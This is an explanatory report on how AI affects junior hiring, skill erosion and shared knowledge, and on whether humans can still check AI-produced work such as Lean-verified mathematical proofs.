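Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth for people aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

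| Adjusted for | Growth gap, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Of the three adjustments, the one for education changes the estimate most. The pandemic disrupted schooling, so employers may have become warier of recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The true figure could be near either end of the range. With all three adjustments, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the possibility that there is no gap.

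The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large national survey. The two figures were close in professional, information and financial services, where both were above 20 points. They differed most in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment grew faster in exposed jobs according to the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference.

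The timing also makes it harder to blame AI, because young people's employment in exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and some of the later fall only reversed that boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that employment in exposed jobs has fallen about 30 points relative to the least exposed jobs since its peak in 2020. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, and the other 17 took employment below its relative level before the boom.

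Hiring also fell before many firms were using AI. Only 5.4 percent of American firms had adopted it by early 2024, according to the economist David Deming's article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, in the newsletter Forked Lightning. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that other causes probably contributed to the early decline. When they adjusted for changes in each firm's total employment, the fall became significant only in 2024.

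Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have cut hiring in 2023 because they expected AI to take over the work soon. They could not test this directly. If they are right, employers that overestimated AI may start hiring beginners again. But AI can now do many tasks that it could not do in 2023, so some of those expectations may have since come true.

### The case against remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that other researchers have blamed AI for the effects of working from home. AI and working from home affected largely the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for exposure to both, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. Comparing software developers with electricians therefore cannot show which change mattered.

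They analyzed 243 million hires and 407 million job ads from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. On its own, exposure to AI predicted a fall in the share of hires going to juniors, and exposure to remote work predicted a similar one. To separate the two effects, the researchers used occupations that were more exposed to one than the other, such as lawyers, who are relatively more exposed to remote work, and receptionists, who are relatively more exposed to AI. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

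The estimated effect of remote work on junior hiring is moderate. Financial analysts are much more likely than carpenters to work from home. By 2025, the share of hires going to juniors rather than seniors had fallen by about 5 percentage points for financial analysts relative to carpenters.

Remote work could discourage junior hiring because beginners are harder to supervise and teach from a distance. Deming describes research by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, which found that software engineers at a large company received more feedback when they sat near their colleagues. Senior engineers wrote more code when they worked from home, because they spent less time mentoring.

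Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that even among jobs people can't do from home, such as bank teller and filing clerk, young people's employment grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler identify juniors from job titles and work histories in online profiles, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age.

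Hosseini and Lichtinger's results also suggest that AI played a role, because junior employment at a firm began to fall about two quarters after it first advertised for someone to install AI. But firms that embraced remote work were later more likely to invest in AI, according to research by Schubert that Deming cites, so remote work may also have led the adopters to hire fewer juniors. Deming thinks remote work came first and made office tasks easier for AI to do by moving them into shared documents and message threads.

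Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI on employment, and their data end in 2025. Since then, the gap in the payroll data has kept widening, even though remote work has settled at about a quarter of American workdays. AI is therefore a more likely cause of the recent decline than of the decline in 2022 and 2023.

The latest figures from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* show that young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was still falling in October 2026. Over the previous year, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 5.4 percent for women aged 22 to 25 and 3.1 percent for men of the same age. In the least exposed fifth, it fell by 3.6 percent for young women and grew by 1.1 percent for young men. Much of the recent fall for young women therefore has little to do with how exposed their jobs are.

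### Why job ads tell a different story

In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York report that junior and senior job ads moved roughly in parallel within occupations exposed to AI. They also report that ads for these occupations began to decline relative to others before ChatGPT's release, and that the gap stopped growing after 2023.

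An equal fall in ads for junior and senior jobs can still hurt beginners more, because new graduates need a vacancy to get started, while senior employees usually already have a job. Employers can also advertise as many positions as before but fill more of them with experienced people, as Lodefalk and colleagues suggest happened in Sweden.

Neither point fully reconciles the evidence, because other researchers did find a change in job ads. Lambert and Schindler found that the share of ads asking for three years' experience or less fell in occupations exposed to AI or remote work, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found fewer ads for junior jobs at firms that adopted AI. The results may depend on how each team decides which ads are junior, and payroll records are better evidence than ads of who got a job.

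### A temporary freeze or a permanent change

Employers may cut junior hiring for a few years and then resume it, or they may need fewer juniors permanently. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models both possibilities. In the model, firms have a fixed number of tasks and divide them between juniors and more productive seniors. Each period, some juniors learn enough to become seniors, and some people at both levels leave.

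The number of seniors is steady when promotions replace the seniors who leave. This determines the long-run ratio:

juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave / (share of juniors who qualify × share of juniors who stay)

For example, suppose a firm has 100 seniors and 200 juniors, and a fifth of each group leaves every year, so the firm loses 20 seniors a year. If 12.5 percent of juniors qualify as seniors each year, that is 25 people, of whom 20 stay and replace the seniors who left. The ratio of juniors to seniors is 0.2 / (0.125 × 0.8), or 2.

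This formula does not include worker productivity. If AI makes everyone more productive, the firm eventually needs fewer people at both levels, but it still needs two juniors to keep each senior position filled. If AI instead helps juniors qualify faster, the firm permanently needs fewer juniors per senior.

The table applies the model to this firm, assuming that a senior does twice as much work as a junior. In one case, AI raises everyone's output by 25 percent. In the other, it doubles the share of juniors who qualify each year.

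| | Juniors | Seniors | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| Higher output, first year | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Higher output, long run | 160 | 80 | 2 |
| Faster learning, first year | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| Faster learning, long run | 133 | 133 | 1 |

When output rises, the firm has more senior capacity than it needs, so it gives the seniors more of the work and cuts the number of juniors by 40 percent. It then promotes fewer people, so seniors gradually become scarcer and junior hiring recovers. The ratio of juniors to seniors returns to its old level, but the long-run number of juniors is still 20 percent lower than before AI.

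Hiring can also swing before it settles. In one of the paper's illustrations, the number of juniors falls from about 43 to fewer than one, rebounds to 40 and drops to 26 before settling near 30. This happens when seniors are much more productive than juniors and juniors qualify quickly, so that each gap in hiring soon becomes a shortage of seniors. Friebel and colleagues call people who look for their first job during a freeze a "lost cohort," while those who enter the job market next benefit from the shortage.

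The model includes only one improvement in AI, but AI keeps improving. If output per worker in the example rose by 5 percent every year and the number of tasks stayed the same, the firm would keep about 1.5 juniors per senior while the improvement continued. A series of temporary freezes could therefore look permanent for many years. But a firm that finds more work to do as its costs fall would need more people than the model predicts.

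The model also has only one kind of task, so it cannot represent AI taking over juniors' work but not seniors'. Hosseini and Lichtinger's evidence from job ads suggests that something like this is happening. Friebel and colleagues also do not consider the possibility that AI slows learning. If half as many juniors qualified each year, the formula would require four juniors per senior instead of two, and a firm that cut junior hiring would run short of seniors sooner.

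### What would tell a freeze from a permanent fall

The early evidence looks more like the effect of higher output than of faster learning. In the model, faster learning reduces junior employment only after more juniors have qualified, but hiring in exposed American industries fell almost immediately. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that promotions rose only slightly at the firms that adopted AI.

But the rebound that should follow a hiring freeze has not appeared. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update from ADP, that July 2026 was the 34th month in a row in which young people's employment in exposed jobs was lower than a year earlier. Senior workers have not become scarce in the payroll data either, so employers may not yet feel any need to replace them. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 percent between November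 2022 and June 2026.

According to the business school IMD, IBM said it would triple graduate hiring in 2026 and warned that hiring fewer juniors now could cause a shortage of experienced managers within a few years. One company's plan is not enough to show a general recovery in junior hiring, especially since IBM's rivals could wait and hire the people it trains.

Pay could help distinguish the two cases. In the basic model, faster learning lowers junior and senior pay by the same proportion, because juniors accept less in return for quicker promotion and more people qualify as seniors. Higher productivity among seniors raises their pay and lowers juniors' pay, while higher productivity among juniors does the reverse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure to AI, but their data exclude bonuses and shares, and employers may be slow to change salaries.

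The best test would follow the same firms for perhaps ten years and record every hire, promotion and departure. If the drop in junior hiring were a temporary freeze, the number of seniors would fall first, and junior hiring would then recover most at the firms that had cut it most. If faster learning had caused the drop, junior numbers would stay low, but each junior would qualify sooner and the number of seniors would not fall.

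Hollowing out would look different from both. Junior numbers would stay low, juniors would not qualify any faster, and hiring would not recover as the number of seniors fell. This could happen if machines took over the seniors' work too, so that firms did not notice a shortage. Counting promotions alone would be misleading, because a firm short of seniors might promote people who were not ready, so the researchers would also need to test whether newly promoted staff could find errors in a machine's work without its help.

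### When fewer beginners still produce enough experts

A fall in junior jobs does not necessarily cause an equal fall in the number of experts. Suppose an occupation used to take in 100 beginners a year, and 50 of them eventually became experts. If it now takes in 81, it can still produce 50 experts, but only if about 62 percent of beginners become experts instead of 50 percent.

AI could make this possible by speeding up learning, as it seems to have done for some customer-support agents. In the example from Friebel's model, faster learning cuts the number of juniors by a third and raises the number of seniors by a third. But the pupils and programmers who let AI do their work learned less, so a smaller intake could also have a lower success rate.

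Beginners may also stay longer. Fewer juniors left the firms that adopted AI, though departures fell by less than hiring did. If a tenth of the juniors in the example left each year instead of a fifth, the firm would need 178 juniors instead of 200 to replace its 20 departing seniors. Longer stays help only if the juniors are learning and not just waiting for a better job market.

Some beginners may be training at new companies, which the payroll data would miss because they follow established firms and include few with under ten employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that work may have moved to firms outside their sample. But they also cite evidence that new companies built around AI tend to have small, senior teams, which would have few openings for beginners.

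A graduate who becomes a home health aide instead of a programmer may learn a valuable skill, but will not be able to check code. Hiring experienced people from rivals does not increase the number of experts either, because it only moves them between firms. Remote work has made such hiring easier by letting firms recruit over a much wider area.

Employment figures can also make the supply of future experts look healthier than it is. In Ide's model, every beginner still has a job, but some learn from less skilled experts than they would have without automation. In payroll data, a beginner who works from home and sends AI-written drafts to a manager counts the same as one who spends every day beside an expert.

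A direct measure would compare people who finished the same education in different years, such as 2019 and 2024. Five years after each group graduated, researchers would count how many could do the work unaided, including people who had changed employers or never found a job in the field. Sweden's records could already track where these people worked, but researchers would also have to test their skills. The 2024 graduates will not reach the five-year point until 2029.

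## Does the loss of skill feed on itself?

A loss of skill feeds on itself only if it leads to even less practice or training. This could happen if people avoid work they have become bad at, if managers give the work to a machine once it outperforms the workers, or if too few experts remain to teach.

### Accountants who forgot how to do their work

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is about an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. When the firm withdrew its accountants' software, some of them could no longer do part of their job. The study of accountants that Lenharo describes, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), was an early report on the same firm. It says the firm had used the software for over a decade, but the later paper puts it at seven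 years, from 2008 to 2015.

The software handled fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. A company spreads their cost over several years, which accountants call depreciation. In Finland, where the firm worked, each year's depreciation can differ between a company's accounts and its tax return, and an accountant has to track the difference. The law changes often and offers little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly from experience.

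With the software, the accountants only had to enter what each asset had cost and how to depreciate it. The software did the calculations, kept up with changes in the law and filled in forms that looked just like the tax office's. The firm took some precautions against losing the skill. It made one accountant responsible for attending outside training and teaching the others, and anyone could call up the software's explanation of its calculations.

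Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used interviews to trace how the skill disappeared anyway. The software worked so well that the accountants came to rely on it completely. This led to automation complacency, which means assuming that all is well without checking. The accountants stopped following how the software reached its figures and stopped keeping up with tax law. They also sent its reports to the tax office unexamined, although they were legally responsible for the contents. As their skill faded, doing the work by hand would have become harder, which gave them more reason to rely on the software.

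Managers became complacent too. The software saved time and caused no visible problems, so they did little to enforce their own precautions. They encouraged most of the accountants to attend outside training but did not require it, and they never tested what the accountants knew. One accountant recalled not paying attention during internal training because the software already took care of the rules.

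Two of the accountants joined around the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points of the work, so the firm suffered from missed learning as well as skill erosion.

Nobody noticed either problem, because the work had improved. The tax office used to question errors in the firm's reports regularly, but this almost stopped. The software's explanations may even have added to the complacency. The accountants rarely read them, but found it reassuring that they could.

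The loss came to light by accident after managers replaced several systems with one in 2015 to simplify the firm's computing. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountants could not warn the managers about everything the old software did, because they did not know all of it themselves. The one accountant responsible for maintaining that knowledge disliked the decision and soon left.

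Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures, a task the old software had done automatically. The firm had to bring in consultants from the software's maker to trace the errors and produce correct reports.

### How the firm recovered

The accountants retaught themselves the work. They looked up old client records in the software and rebuilt its calculations in spreadsheets. They also studied the law, asked colleagues in other departments for help and wrote manuals. Managers held workshops, sent the accountants to courses run by the Chamber of Commerce and made attendance compulsory. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the firm withdrew the software, the accountants' skill was clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive work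 again, but this time it expected each team to keep the know-how.

The evidence for this account is limited. It comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss of skill themselves. They were recalling events from years earlier, and nobody had tested their skill before or after.

It is also hard to tell whether a feedback loop made the loss worse. The accountants got almost no practice once the software arrived, so their skill would have faded even if they had never become complacent. But complacency helps explain why nobody restored that practice for seven years.

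The recovery depended on people elsewhere who still had the skill. The software's maker understood the calculations, and the Chamber of Commerce could find someone to teach the subject. If every accounting firm had lost the skill, recovery would have been much harder.

### When a loss becomes a spiral

A toy example shows how a temporary loss of skill can become permanent. A team starts with a skill level of 100. Each year it forgets 10 percent of its skill and gains 10 points from practice, so its level stays at 100 as long as it practices. A machine can do the same work at a level of 60, and the firm lets people do the work only while their level is at least 60.

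Suppose the team stops practicing for a few years, perhaps because of a budget cut. After four idle years, its skill is 65.6, still higher than the machine's, so the firm gives the work back to the team. Its skill then climbs toward 100, although it takes 12 years to reach 90. After five idle years, the team's skill is 59.0, slightly lower than the machine's, so the firm leaves the work to the machine and the team's skill keeps falling toward zero.

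A better machine leaves less room for interruptions.

| Machine's level | Longest break from which the team recovers |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4 years |
| 70 | 3 years |
| 80 | 2 years |
| 85 | 1 year |
| Above 100 | None, because practice ends at once |

When the machine's level is above 100, the team loses its practice whatever its starting skill. The firm would give the work to the machine even if the team forgot nothing, so this is not really a spiral.

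The fall to zero also depends on the firm's all-or-nothing rule. If the team always kept a fifth of its practice, which would add 2 a year, its skill would never fall below 20.

### How private effort builds public knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a similar loop for the knowledge a whole community shares. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, needs to know how diseases work and what is wrong with this patient. Each kind makes the other more useful. Details about a patient don't help someone who knows no medicine.

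A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and adds a little to what doctors in general know. But the doctor does this work for the patient. The addition to general knowledge is tiny and mostly benefits other doctors, so it is an externality and does not affect how hard the doctor works.

An AI system that gives accurate advice about a patient leaves the doctor with less reason to investigate the case. The doctor may make a better decision today, but doctors as a group add less to general knowledge, and what they already know goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. As general knowledge declines, investigating a case becomes less rewarding, so doctors put in even less effort.

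The model measures general knowledge by its precision, X, which is higher when people's beliefs are closer to the truth:

1/(X next period) = 1/(X + K) + V

K is the knowledge that people's effort adds, and V measures how much the world changes between periods. As an invented example, suppose V is 0.1 and K is 5 each period. X then stays at 5, because 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 1/5. If people halve their effort, K falls to 2.5 and X drops to about 4.3 in the next period. If effort stayed at that level, X would level off at about 3.9. But people respond to the lower X by making less effort, so K falls further.

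### What a collapse requires

Whether general knowledge levels off or collapses depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that general knowledge can get stuck in a decline to zero only if this elasticity is above 4. At an elasticity of 5, a 10 percent fall in the reward would cut effort by about 41 percent.

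The threshold of 4 comes from what happens when general knowledge is already low. If knowledge then halves, maintaining it takes only about a quarter of the effort, but the reward for effort also falls, to about 71 percent of what it was. At an elasticity of 2, the lower reward cuts effort to half, which is more than enough to maintain knowledge, so it grows again. At an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

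If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI still lowers general knowledge, but that knowledge settles at some level above zero. If the elasticity is above 4, a community can sustain its general knowledge only if it starts with enough, as in the toy example, and otherwise loses it all. More accurate AI raises the amount a community needs, and beyond a certain accuracy, general knowledge collapses no matter how much the community starts with.

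The elasticity is therefore crucial, but Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured it. It probably varies between settings. Many of the pupils in Turkey just asked the chatbot for answers, while doctors must complete years of training, which keeps their effort from falling too far. Researchers could estimate the elasticity by randomly varying what people earn for working out a problem themselves and recording how much effort they make.

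A collapse to zero also requires AI to add nothing to general knowledge, but AI already makes discoveries in fields such as mathematics, where computers can check the results. When Acemoglu and colleagues include such contributions in their model, general knowledge can still fall to a low level, but not to zero.

The model also assumes that advice about a particular case is useless without general knowledge. That assumption seems too strong, because a patient can recover by taking the right drug even if nobody understands how it works. If good advice is useful on its own, people lose less from a decline in general knowledge than the model implies.

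### Experts who keep contributing

In the model, everyone is alike, and each generation chooses its effort once before the next replaces it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out older experts who work to preserve knowledge and pass it on. Anthropologists have argued that grandmothers played a similar role in human evolution by providing for children and sharing what they had learned over decades. Robbins argues that these experts would keep contributing even when AI gives everyone else good advice, because they are not motivated by the reward that AI reduces.

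Including these experts in the model keeps general knowledge from falling to zero. If everyone else in the numerical example stops contributing, but a few experts still add 0.1 each period (2 percent of the original contribution), general knowledge settles at about 0.95. Most of the knowledge is still lost, but this small group preserves almost a fifth of it.

But older experts gained their skill as beginners, by working through difficult cases. If beginners no longer learn this way, each generation of experts may know less than the one before, as can happen in Ide's model. Older experts can slow this decline, but they can stop it only if somebody learns enough to replace them.

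The loop can also run in opposite directions for different people. In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, people differ in how well they deal with unreliable AI. Those who start with an advantage put in more effort and become more skilled, while others put in less and fall behind. The population can end up split into a skilled group and an unskilled one, with few people in between.

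### What happened on Stack Overflow

The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow is a good place to look for this kind of decline. A programmer who solves a rare problem mainly wants working software, but posting the solution there can help thousands of others.

*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that new questions on the site fell from 108,563 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 25,566 in December 2024. Catrinescu's figures imply that they fell by 96 percent in the roughly three years to December 2025, compared with almost half in the eight years before ChatGPT.

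Researchers disagree about how much of the early decline ChatGPT caused. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, cite estimates of 25 percent and 14 percent, but warn that such estimates can reflect an existing trend rather than an effect of AI. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, such as legal or technical help, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the advice communities did not shrink relative to the others, and the results rule out a decline of more than 3.4 percent.

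Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had an effect. Different types of community were already diverging at rates as large as the published estimates, which is a good reason to doubt precise figures for the first few months. But the later decline on Stack Overflow was so much faster than the earlier trend that AI is still the most likely main cause.

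The remaining questions are harder. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AI to sort 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025 by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33 percent before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years later, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. They conclude that easy knowledge is eroding first while more complex knowledge persists.

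However, these are shares of a much smaller total. If they apply to the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from roughly 16,000 a month in November 2022 to about 2,100 in December 2025. Programmers are therefore posting far fewer questions, both hard and easy.

The decline is concentrated among newer users, while experienced contributors have remained active, according to research cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). This fits Robbins's argument that experts keep contributing, but it raises the question of who will replace them.

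Stack Overflow's decline supports only the first part of the loop, in which people who get help from AI contribute less to public knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may now work through the same problems in private chats or company documents, or spend the time they save on harder problems. Nobody has shown the rest of the loop, in which the loss of public answers leaves programmers knowing less and makes them put in even less effort. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that this loss also harms AI tools, but any harm has not been visible so far, because the tools have improved enormously as people asked fewer questions on the site.

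### When lost skill outweighs the help

A loss of skill that eventually levels off can still be large enough to cancel out the machine's benefit. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* works out when this happens. The table uses invented numbers to show a simplified version of its argument.

| | No AI | Moderate AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a skilled worker | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Output of an unskilled worker | 10 | 10 | 15 |
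| Share of workers who are skilled in the long run | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Average output in the long run | 15 | 10.75 | 15.75 |

Moderate AI makes skilled workers more productive, while unskilled workers use it to produce as much as before with less effort. At first, half the workers are still skilled, so average output rises from 15 to 17.5. But unskilled workers now learn less from their work, so fewer of them become skilled. Average output eventually falls to 10.75, 28 percent lower than without AI. To keep average output at 15, a third of the workers would have to remain skilled.

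Strong AI raises average output above its original level, although the workers never regain their skill. A firm in this position might regret adopting moderate AI, but would have no reason of its own to give up strong AI.

The loss outweighs the gain only if AI greatly reduces learning and skills fade quickly. In the example, moderate AI increases a skilled worker's advantage over an unskilled one by half, from 10 to 15, but cuts the share of skilled workers by nine-tenths. If AI had less effect on learning, average output would rise. Almost everyone would eventually become skilled, with or without AI, if people hardly forgot anything. Basic skills that people rarely forget are therefore at less risk than advanced or recently learned ones.

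### How quickly people correct the loss

A shortage of experts can correct itself if it raises their pay and more people train as a result. But this takes at least as long as the training, and the number of beginners can overshoot, as it does in Friebel's model of junior hiring. Employers also have to notice the shortage before they pay more, but at the accounting firm, the software hid the loss of skill for seven years. The American payroll data show little sign of this correction in base pay yet.

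People may also retrain after a failure or a scare. The accounting firm recovered much of its skill within about two years of withdrawing its software, but this came nine years after it started using it. The US Navy also began to bring back its training in star navigation nine years after ending it.

The firm's correction began because its managers wanted simpler computing, and the Navy's began because it was worried about attacks on GPS. Neither was a response to a machine failure. People get fewer warnings that they have lost a skill when their machines are more reliable.

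A slow response makes the loss harder to reverse. In the toy example with a machine at 60, after five idle years, a course that adds 1 point of skill is enough to get the team practicing again. After ten idle years, the course would have to add 25 points. If the machine's level is above 100, no single course will work, because the team will stop practicing again as soon as the course ends.

A failure can also lead people to rely more on machines. When the accountants struggled with the work, they asked for the automatic functions back. Managers refused because they thought accountants should have the skill themselves. Another firm might have bought the functions and left the accountants as dependent as before.

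Regulators can require people to practice before anything fails, as they do for pilots and reactor operators. Making people legally responsible for the machine's work may not be enough. Finnish accountants can face penalties for misconduct in tax reporting, including prison in extreme cases. The accountants at this firm still sent off reports without checking them, and they had little to fear as long as the software was right.

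Acemoglu and colleagues consider a much more drastic form of regulation. In their model, AI that is too accurate makes people worse off in the long run, because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the better advice. A regulator could suppress the AI's advice until people had rebuilt their general knowledge, and then limit its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think this is politically infeasible. It would also mean giving patients worse advice today for the sake of future patients.

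The model also supports a response with fewer drawbacks, which is to get better at collecting and sharing what people learn. In the model, this always makes people better off because everyone gains more from each person's effort. The accountants did this on a small scale when they wrote manuals after relearning their work. But manuals cannot fully pass on tacit knowledge, so people would still need to practice and learn from experts.

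## Can work be checked without the lost skill?

Losing human verifiers does little harm if a machine or a simple test can catch errors in the work, as supporters of the view that automation shifts skill upward would expect. But if only a skilled person can catch them, a firm that loses the skill may keep making mistakes without knowing it.

Checking an answer often takes much less skill than finding it. Few people could quickly work out which two smaller numbers multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 and 97 do. Catalini and colleagues worry about a shortage of verifiers, but they accept that there are cases of "easy verification," such as mathematical proofs and predictions of how proteins fold. They contrast these with "shaky verification," in which people can make something long before they can check it. For example, chemists made the drug thalidomide before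 biologists could verify its long-term effects.

### Proofs too long for anyone to read

Mathematics is the best case for doing without human verifiers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Nobody could read it all, but the nonprofit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and announced the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

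A proof in Lean must spell out every step so completely that a computer can check it against fixed rules of logic. A small part of the Lean program, called the kernel, does this checking and rejects any step that doesn't follow, no matter how many mistakes the AI model that wrote the proof makes.

The kernel could have a bug, and Lean has had bugs before. But programmers have written separate versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. The kernel also applies rigid rules, while an AI model works statistically, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistake.

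A proof can also establish things that no test could. A test can show that a method is fast, but not that a faster one is impossible. In November 2026, an OpenAI model proved such a limit for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers used in graphics, science and AI. The usual method takes about n³ steps for two tables with n rows and n columns. The model proved that the best possible method takes about n^(9/4) steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 8.

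Some software can have the same protection. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a system that translates cryptographic code into Lean. AI programs then write proofs that the code meets its specification, and Lean's kernel checks every proof. The AI cannot get a false proof accepted, but people still have to trust the translation and the specification.

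In Gan and Gan's model, staff are least prepared for an outage when their checker is very good. A proof checker largely avoids this danger, because anyone can run it on their own computer. So losing the ability to check long proofs by hand does little harm to the reliability of mathematics, as long as somebody has written the proofs in Lean.

### Whether the statement says what people meant

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement is the right one. Suppose a programmer who wants software to sort a list of names requires only that "the output is in alphabetical order." A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

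The same question arose with the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the startup Physical Superintelligence proved in November 2026 with an Anthropic model. The conjecture implies that quantum computers have no exponential advantage over ordinary ones on most random data. Two independent implementations of Lean checked the four final theorems, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). But according to the company's documentation, a human reader must still confirm that the Lean statement matches the published conjecture. One of the theorems also depends on an earlier result by other researchers that nobody had translated into Lean.

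The Lean version of a proof sometimes differs from the paper. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports that the Lean proof about matrix multiplication covers only methods that never divide, while OpenAI's paper makes a broader claim. In October, OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic puzzles are to solve. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound on the solving time than the paper but still disproves the hypothesis. Only someone who knows the subject can judge whether such a difference matters.

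As a partial remedy, members of the Lean community have discussed publishing an agreed version of the statement as a target. A program can then check that a proof establishes that exact statement without added assumptions. Experts would have to get the statement right only once, and it may be a few lines long even when the proof takes millions. A field would then need far fewer verifiers, though it would still need some.

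### Proofs that people trust but don't understand

Scott Aaronson, who co-wrote the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, considers its proof correct but does not fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. Many mathematicians are in this position. When OpenAI released 372 results in one day in October 2026, almost nobody had understood any of the proofs, according to Aaronson in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026). Only some came with Lean certificates. One result, on the Hodge conjecture, was retracted over a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches.

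People can know that a proof is correct without understanding it, but they may need to understand it to recognize its other uses. OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication contained a second major result that the company had not announced. It concerns how many steps the simple logic circuits inside computer chips need to check a list for repeated items. Researchers had been looking for such a result since the early 1970s. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that two outside experts, Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed it in the paper's summary. Zamir thinks it may be more important than the main result.

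Williams and Zamir could point this out because they knew what their field had been trying and failing to do, whereas a proof checker doesn't rank theorems by importance. The second result is not fully in Lean either. Zamir is sure that it is correct, but this relies on an expert's judgment that the remaining step takes little extra mathematics.

Understanding the work also seems to depend on old skills. When OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had been working on the problem since about 2009. Moshkovitz studied the proof with several colleagues and an AI model, and within a few weeks was explaining it to other researchers. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, but someone with the same AI model and no experience of the problem would probably have taken much longer to understand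 it.

There may also be too few such people. In a post on Planet Musings (2026), the physicist Matt Strassler writes that the world doesn't have enough experts to verify all the October papers and condense them into something useful. AI may soon do more of this work too. Russell Impagliazzo, a computer scientist who co-proposed the exponential time hypothesis, says in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he expects AI to do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, but only "until next year, when AI progresses further."

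### Diagnoses, legal arguments and software designs

Most work has no equivalent of a formal statement. A doctor cannot write down rules that separate every correct diagnosis from every wrong one, and a patient may recover after the wrong treatment or die after the right one. A lawyer may not find out whether an argument is sound until a judge rules on it. A software design can pass every test today and turn out two years later to be too complicated to change.

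Simple tests can still check parts of this work. For example, a clerk or a computer program can confirm that a court case cited in a legal argument exists and is quoted accurately. But it takes a lawyer to judge whether the case supports the argument and to notice a more relevant case it leaves out.

Omissions are especially hard to catch. A laboratory can establish whether a growth removed during a colonoscopy was an adenoma, but it cannot test an adenoma that the doctor and the AI both overlooked. A hospital that checked only removed growths could find that every diagnosis was correct while its doctors were missing more and more adenomas.

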